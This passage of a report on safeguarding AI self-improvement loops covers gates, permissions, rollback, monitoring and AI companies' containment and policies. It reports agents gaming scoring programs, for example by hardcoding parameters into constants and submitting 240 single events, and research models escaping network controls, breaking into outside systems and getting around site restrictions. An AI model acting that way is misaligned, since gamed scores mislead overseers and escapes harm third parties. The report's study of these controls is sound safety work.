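In one task, agents had to design the smallest transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) that could add two ten-digit numbers. The score depended on how many adjustable values the network had. The agents took a working network with five, turned four of them into fixed constants in the program code, and reported a network with only one. In another task, agents searched for a better quantum error-correcting code, and the scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses. An unconfirmed code scored 0.81, and a confirmed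 but less ambitious one scored 0.80.

The other two cases came from a search for planets in measurements of star brightness. A planet slightly dims its star when it passes in front. The first scoring program accepted apparent dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light. The next version limited the credit for common types of signal but not for single events, so an agent submitted 240 single events.

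That agent had written its plan in its notebook, and the agents in the addition task mentioned the constants when asked about possible problems. Ganesan therefore recommends reading agents' notebooks as an easy way to find objective hacking. As with models' written reasoning, this may stop working if the gate also uses the notebooks to reject candidates.

According to Ganesan, hidden tests and trials of each scoring program on known right and wrong answers kept the results trustworthy. In the planet search, though, data hidden from the agents gave little protection at first, because the same faulty rules scored both the hidden and the public data. When the corrected program rescored the same list of claims, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75.

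A more basic mistake went unnoticed when an agent wrote the scoring program itself. It had chosen the problem of finding a better sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record is 180. The agent wanted 186 comparisons to score 0 and 175 to score 1, but it entered the two limits in the wrong order. For a network with n comparisons, the kernel therefore used

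score = (n − 175) / 11

This gave the record network a score of 0.45, while a worse network with 186 comparisons got a perfect 1. A new record of 179 comparisons would have scored 0.36, so the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the final report. No agent found such a network, so the mistake did no harm.

The kernel had tested the scoring program on eight known cases, and another agent had tried to fool it with 23 invalid solutions. The program passed because these checks covered only whether it accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, not whether better networks got higher scores. Ganesan now plans to check that too. Anderson had made a similar point about testing a computer's security by having a team try to break in. If the team fails, that shows only that it didn't find a way in.

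Automatic checks can still be valuable. In an earlier run, the system believed the record was a code with 215 words and was about to search for a larger one. An auditing agent found a published code with 223 words. Without that check, the system could have copied a known result and reported it as a discovery.

### What belongs in the protected part

Anderson also describes a simple way to set out permissions in a table, with a row for each program or user and a column for each thing they might use. For a self-modification loop, it could look like this.

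| | Editable code | Evaluator, gate and hidden test data | Permissions and budget | Logs and archive | Choice of version to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Read; edit a copy | No access | Read | Read | No access |
| Candidate being tested | Read; edit a copy | No access | Read | No access | No access |
| Gate | Read | Read and run | Read | Read; add entries | Change |
| Authorised people | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read; add entries | Change |

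The proposer needs some feedback from tests, so designers usually give it one set of tasks and hide another. Hiding the evaluator's code from the proposer also helps, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on invented tool use.

File permissions keep the proposer from altering the test data, but the data may have been bad from the start. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contaminated benchmarks can leave lasting flaws in later versions of a coding agent. Designers therefore need to know where their tests came from and check them before putting them in the protected part.

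The agent's permissions also belong there, or it could give itself access to everything else. In the hyperagent experiments, where the program that proposes edits can rewrite itself, Zhang and colleagues ran all agent-written code in containers (isolated environments) with a restricted workspace and no general internet access. The Infinity Machine allows internet access only while agents choose and audit a problem. Its agents can't publish anything, so a person has to take every step outside the system.

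Isolation limits the damage that a bad version can do, but it doesn't stop the loop from keeping that version. The hyperagent archive accepts working agents regardless of their scores, which is reasonable in an experiment that doesn't deploy them. A system that does real work also needs a gate that rejects bad versions.

A budget has to stop a run before the money is spent. One agent in the Infinity Machine spent $7.15 in 40 minutes, which brought the session's total to $13.88, over its $10 limit. Ganesan then added a limit for each run, normally $4, which the kernel checks before every call to the language model. A run can now exceed its limit by at most the cost of one call. Zhang and colleagues also limited the time, memory and computing power available to hyperagents.

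The logs have to be outside the agent because people use them to find out what it did. Li and colleagues recommend an append-only log of every tool call, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. They also want each action linked to the input that caused it, so an investigator can trace a harmful action to a document or tool result. Zhang and colleagues recorded all prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures, and published the records.

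The last column of the table includes the rule for what runs when nothing passes. In the experiments on permission checks, loops kept running unsafe programs because they fell back on the current version even when it had failed too. The Infinity Machine's gate compares candidates with the current version, but that comparison alone can't show whether the current version is still safe. A loop also needs tests that the current version must keep passing, and a rule in the protected part that pauses the system if no version passes them.

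### Approval before the change, rollback after it

A stricter design would send every action with an outside effect, including any update to the model, through a fixed layer that the system could not rewrite. Any tampering with the layer's code or logs would leave visible traces. Before each change to the weights, code or rules, a responsible person would have to sign a readable description of it. The riskiest changes would also need approval from two validators built in different ways.

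The signature makes somebody accountable, but it doesn't prove that the description is complete. For the cached search tool from the first section, the description might be "store search results to avoid reading the disk again". This would be true, but a busy reviewer might well sign it without realising that the tool would go on returning text from closed folders. The signature also has to apply to the exact files, or the system could change them after approval. Software can link the signature to the files with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change.

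A second validator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of dangerous changes independently, only 1% will get past both. But if neither tests what happens when an administrator withdraws a permission, both will approve the cached search tool.

Some bad changes will get through any of these checks, so the system also needs a way to undo them. For software, this can be as simple as loading an earlier version from the archive. The archive has to include the agent's notes, prompts and settings as well as its code, or the fault may survive the rollback.

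Rollback doesn't reverse what the faulty version did while it was running. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has properly defined rollback for effects outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent has sent. They propose recording each step before it happens and undoing the reversible ones. Irreversible steps need a check beforehand.

This problem is much worse for robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken. Testing also causes wear, so a gripper may no longer behave as it did when the old software passed its tests. The evaluator is less reliable too, because it depends on sensors, people or learned detectors. If a sensor records a failed grasp as a success, the robot may learn to repeat it.

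Luo and colleagues make safe and affordable practice one of the conditions for lasting improvement in such systems. A loop that edits a robot's controller would therefore need limits during testing, for example on force and speed, and its budget would have to include wear on the robot. A candidate could run in simulation first, but a simulator can be wrong, like any other evaluator.

### What protection costs

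Checking edits slows improvement. The Infinity Machine's gate took 57 minutes and $8.22 to test the playbook. At that rate, checking 80 edits one at a time would take 76 hours and cost about $660. Running each task five times to reduce the effect of chance would raise this to about 16 days and $3,300. That is still much cheaper than the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run, but the gate used only five simple programming tasks, and testing on realistic work would cost far more.

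Protecting too much of a system can also block useful changes. The Infinity Machine's protected kernel assigns each agent a search strategy, such as "replace the core algorithm", from a list in the kernel. On mathematical problems, some strategies led agents to return their starting solution almost unchanged. The system could learn to choose these strategies less often, but it couldn't write better ones. Ganesan replaced the poor strategies by hand, and the next mathematics session produced one of the system's four record results.

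These strategies have no direct effect on grading, so there was no strong safety reason to protect them. Ganesan wants future versions to propose new strategies through the gate. Moving them to the genome would also make the kernel smaller and so easier to verify.

Human review is the slowest step. Suppose a loop accepts 200 edits a day and its reviewers can read 20 of them carefully. If five of the 200 are harmful and the reviewers choose at random, they have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. They can do better by concentrating on edits that affect permissions, network access or stored data. But the program that sorts the edits then needs protection too, because it determines which ones people see. For the cached search tool, it would have to detect that a change meant to save time also affects permissions.

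The protected part itself needs updating. Ganesan rewrote the scoring program for the planet search four times, and the one for a computer-chip task needed four corrections, including one for another reversed score, before its results could be trusted. A kernel that nobody could change would have kept all these faults. *AgentKernel* suggests that clearly separating the security layer from the agent makes such updates easier, because engineers can test and replace the layer without rewriting the agent.

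However, an update makes stored scores out of date. The Infinity Machine stores the raw test output under a label that includes the scoring program, and recalculates the score each time it is needed. This keeps the kernel from treating an old program's output as a new one's. Engineers can also test a new gate on edits that people have already judged. If the new gate accepts an edit that the old one rightly rejected, such as the one that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers, they should find out why before using the new gate.

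Who writes the updates also matters. Anderson warned that anyone who maintained a secure system could hide a way around its controls, and wanted only people with full security clearance to write the critical parts. Ganesan wrote the Infinity Machine's kernel and scoring programs with Claude's help, and versions of Claude also propose the system's edits. The proposer can't write to the kernel during a run, but a mistake that Claude models tend to make could be in both the edit and the test meant to catch it.

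## How far are the loops at AI companies bound today?

AI companies have technical controls that can keep a model in training off the internet and stop its output within seconds. Larger decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to work on its successor, still depend on policies that the companies write and interpret themselves.

### How a company's loop differs from a prototype

The Darwin Gödel Machine edited one agent's scaffold and did not change the language model. At an AI company, models help write the code that trains the next model and the code that serves it to users. They also run many of the experiments. People choose the direction of the research and approve releases.

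By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Tom's Hardware reports that the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic concedes that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, so the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but it does indicate how much code there is to review. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, the typical engineer would be merging 6.4 lines of AI-written code for every line they used to merge.

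By September, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and collaborating on 90%, according to Scribner. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). Scribner also cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments and correct much of the work, while people direct them.

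In one internal test that comes close to self-modification, Anthropic has each new model try to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test covers one piece of code, and a real training run has many other parts, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times as fast.

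A company's loop is harder to bind than a prototype's because the boundary of the protected part is less clear. The Infinity Machine's kernel is a fixed list of files. A company whose models write most of its code has to decide which code the models may change without special checks, and that decision covers its tests, monitoring software and access controls.

### How much faster research has become

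METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the results, and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises them. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

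METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

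When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in the speed of progress.

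METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has exactly doubled, from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs of this.

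Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible because competitors could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. But the published benchmark data alone make a weaker case than the one METR's staff saw.

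A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Capabilities grow through two inputs, training compute and better algorithms:

growth in capabilities = growth in training compute + growth from better algorithms

Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute 3 units, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

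Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × experimental compute)

With the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

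The agreement proves little, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If research work counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, tripling the rate would take only 5.2 times as much work. Staff may also misjudge their own speed. Still, even a fivefold increase would greatly strain any safeguard that relies on people reading changes at their old pace.

### What OpenAI enforces by machine

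In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September another research model found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

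OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself.

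Research can also be riskier than public use because the models haven't finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Research projects can be larger too. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer it runs on, and network boundaries isolate the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps. After an incident in September, the company added blocks in two independent layers.

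OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. It works in the software that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to add a stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops. This design is much safer than that of the loops in the permission experiments, which kept running the current program when nothing passed the tests.

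Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor are that its check runs every time, that nobody can tamper with it, and that people can check it completely. Control Room comes close to meeting the first, because it covers every research job in which a model produces output. Whether it meets the other two is harder to judge from outside.

Much of the 35-second delay occurs because the system, like the cached search tool, briefly stores the result of a permission check instead of repeating the check constantly. OpenAI's stored permissions expire, so withdrawing a permission soon takes effect. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

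A fast stop helps only after a person or a monitor has noticed a problem. If Control Room had halted the September run as soon as a person acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the model reached the internet, instead of nearly three hours after. The halt itself would have taken only 35 seconds of that time. In 19 minutes, 10,000 agents can do more work than a single agent does in 130 days. OpenAI now halts runs automatically when its monitors detect internet access, which can remove the wait for a person, but the monitors still have to detect it quickly.

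Monitoring also uses a lot of compute, adding about 20% overhead at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026). A company could train faster by monitoring less, just as the consent programs reduced their overhead by asking for permission less often.

### What depends on policy

After the research stage, OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, and the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It still monitors every use of its most advanced models, but relies less on isolation and more on alignment and on classifiers that detect dangerous requests or actions. Staff who use its coding agent, Codex, normally have to turn on Auto-Review, which checks for risky actions and refers them back to the user.

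Internal deployment may matter more than training for a self-modification loop. A model in an isolated training environment can't easily change the company's software, but a model with access to the source code might change the software that trains or monitors its successor. Control Room can bind such a model only if the model can't weaken Control Room through an edit that looks routine.

OpenAI requires a safety review of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, and people decide the result. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the Astra model had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it more widely.

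Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject safeguards recommended by its internal Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its highest risk level, Critical, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

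OpenAI also wants a written argument for safety before training continues. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write such arguments, called safety cases, to set out the evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines for now. A safety case could become a binding constraint if the training system could not start without an approved one, though someone would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.

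Anthropic's policy has a threshold specifically for automated research. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, it has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. METR's figures can't settle the question, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. METR also uses a slightly different baseline, comparing recent progress with a fixed period, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate.

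Anthropic's own statements show how much wording can matter near such a threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a true value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. With this much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.97 is practically the same as 2, but it falls below the threshold.

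METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. A company that wants to be warned early could trigger the warning when the upper end of the estimate reaches 2. This would cause some false alarms, but they should do much less harm than a late warning.

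Google DeepMind's policy also sets capability thresholds, and so do the policies of eight other companies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A threshold binds a company only to the extent that the company measures the capability honestly and does what its policy promises when the threshold is reached.

Competition makes following through harder. Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near its level verifiably did the same, because otherwise a pause would just change who was ahead. In August, it saw no need to pause. As in the argument from selection, a company that obeys a burdensome rule may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI still paused some training for two weeks in August, held back its largest planned run, and paused again in September. Policies can therefore work without a mechanism to enforce them, although both pauses came after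 a model had escaped its controls.

| Safeguard | What enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no internet access in training | Sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries | One overlooked gap may be enough |
| OpenAI: stopping a research job | Control Room | The problem has to come to light first |
| OpenAI: monitoring | Software raises alerts and can stop some jobs | Misses whatever it doesn't recognise |
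| OpenAI: review between stages | People | Leaders can reject safety advice |
| OpenAI: safety documents before training continues | People | Early guidelines, not yet full safety cases |
| Anthropic: threshold for automated research | Anthropic's own judgement | The measurements are too imprecise |
| Pauses | Company leaders | Rivals may continue |

### What outside evaluators can do

METR's staff had unusually good access to Anthropic, including data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

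Anthropic kept control over part of the investigation. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been useful because a company can say that safety comes first and still use nearly all its computing power for capabilities. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

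Outside reviewers have nevertheless found weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other things, the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

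In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can warn the public, which may be enough to make a company change its behaviour, but they aren't part of the loop's gate. To stop a candidate, an evaluator would need the power to withhold approval, and the company's systems would have to block any candidate that lacked it. That would give a small outside organisation a great deal of power, so the arrangement would need clear rules and a way for companies to appeal.

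### What the law requires

Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the leading AI companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He wants Congress to set mandatory national rules for the few companies at the frontier instead.

Some laws already apply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The EU's Act is binding, and companies can choose to follow its code for general-purpose models to show that they comply.

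OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that these rules depend on legal thresholds for computing power, unlike the company's own framework. Computing power is easy to measure, but such thresholds fit self-modification poorly because rewriting a scaffold takes no training and can still make a small model far more capable, as it did for GPT-5.4-nano on spreadsheet tasks. A law could account for this by requiring a new assessment after a large gain in capability, whatever the cause.

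In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government can still act forcefully, as the 19-day ban on Claude Fable 5 showed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

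Rules that apply at release may come too late for a self-modification loop, because a company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The model's work may already be part of that successor by the time the government sees the model.

Lehane also supports a duty to notify outsiders promptly when a model breaks into their systems. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics site, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Prompt reports would help victims limit the damage and help regulators look for patterns across companies, though they wouldn't prevent the first break-in.

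International commitments are even weaker. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

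Any stronger rule must define what it covers. Jackson addresses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group. She asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold depends on speed, so applying it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. An inspector can check a loop's configuration without that estimate, by finding out whether a person approves each new version, whether the proposer can edit the evaluator, and whether anyone can stop the loop. But approval can become a formality, so the inspector would also have to check what reviewers read. And a very fast loop could be dangerous even with a person formally in charge.

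### Should anyone build a fully autonomous loop?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that this is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His main concern is speed. AI works much faster than people, so research accelerates as AI takes over more of it, and people have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, and that it would probably go very badly. He adds that companies or governments could still stop it, the estimates could be wrong, or research could run into bottlenecks. He also wants Congress to see METR's unredacted assessment, which would allow democratic oversight without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

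OpenAI's public position is less absolute. Lehane says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". He hopes automated researchers under human supervision will help make later systems safer, and he expects advanced AI to speed up work on medicines and other scientific problems.

Those benefits may not require full autonomy. A system can help discover a medicine while people still approve every change to its code and training. Removing the need for approval would speed up the research, so the case for full autonomy depends on whether the extra speed is worth the loss of control. It may be, for example if many people would die because of a delay, but the time saved would have to be substantial and the risk small. OpenAI's position also leaves open who would decide that the process had become safe.

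John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks the fear of a runaway superintelligence is less grounded than a more familiar view of recursive self-improvement, in which researchers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next, as they have for years. He says attempts to have models train and improve other models have brought minor gains rather than large creative leaps. This history is a reason to doubt that all recursion leads to an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate is newer evidence that the gains are no longer minor, at least on tasks with clear measures of success.

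Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what those measures show. Modern training rewards models for answers that software can check, so large gains on checkable tasks are expected. Those gains may not carry over to choosing a good research question or recognising that an approach has failed. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers not yet published, and the human researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that weren't working.

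This is better evidence against full autonomy in the near future than against the acceleration that METR measured. The agents in the study worked alone, while people at Anthropic can choose the question, notice a dead end and redirect the model. An automated system may also need less judgement than a good human researcher if it can test thousands of ideas cheaply.

Salvaggio also doubts that there is a clear "self" to improve. A company's loop includes weights, training code, tests, computers and people, and each improvement depends on some signal that replaces a human judgement. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because without new information from outside, the loop may amplify noise instead of getting better.

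He is right that the word "self" hides how many parts are involved, but his doubt is less convincing as a reason not to worry. One model may write the test that its successor has to pass, and a mistake in that test could affect every model that follows, whether or not anyone can identify a "self".
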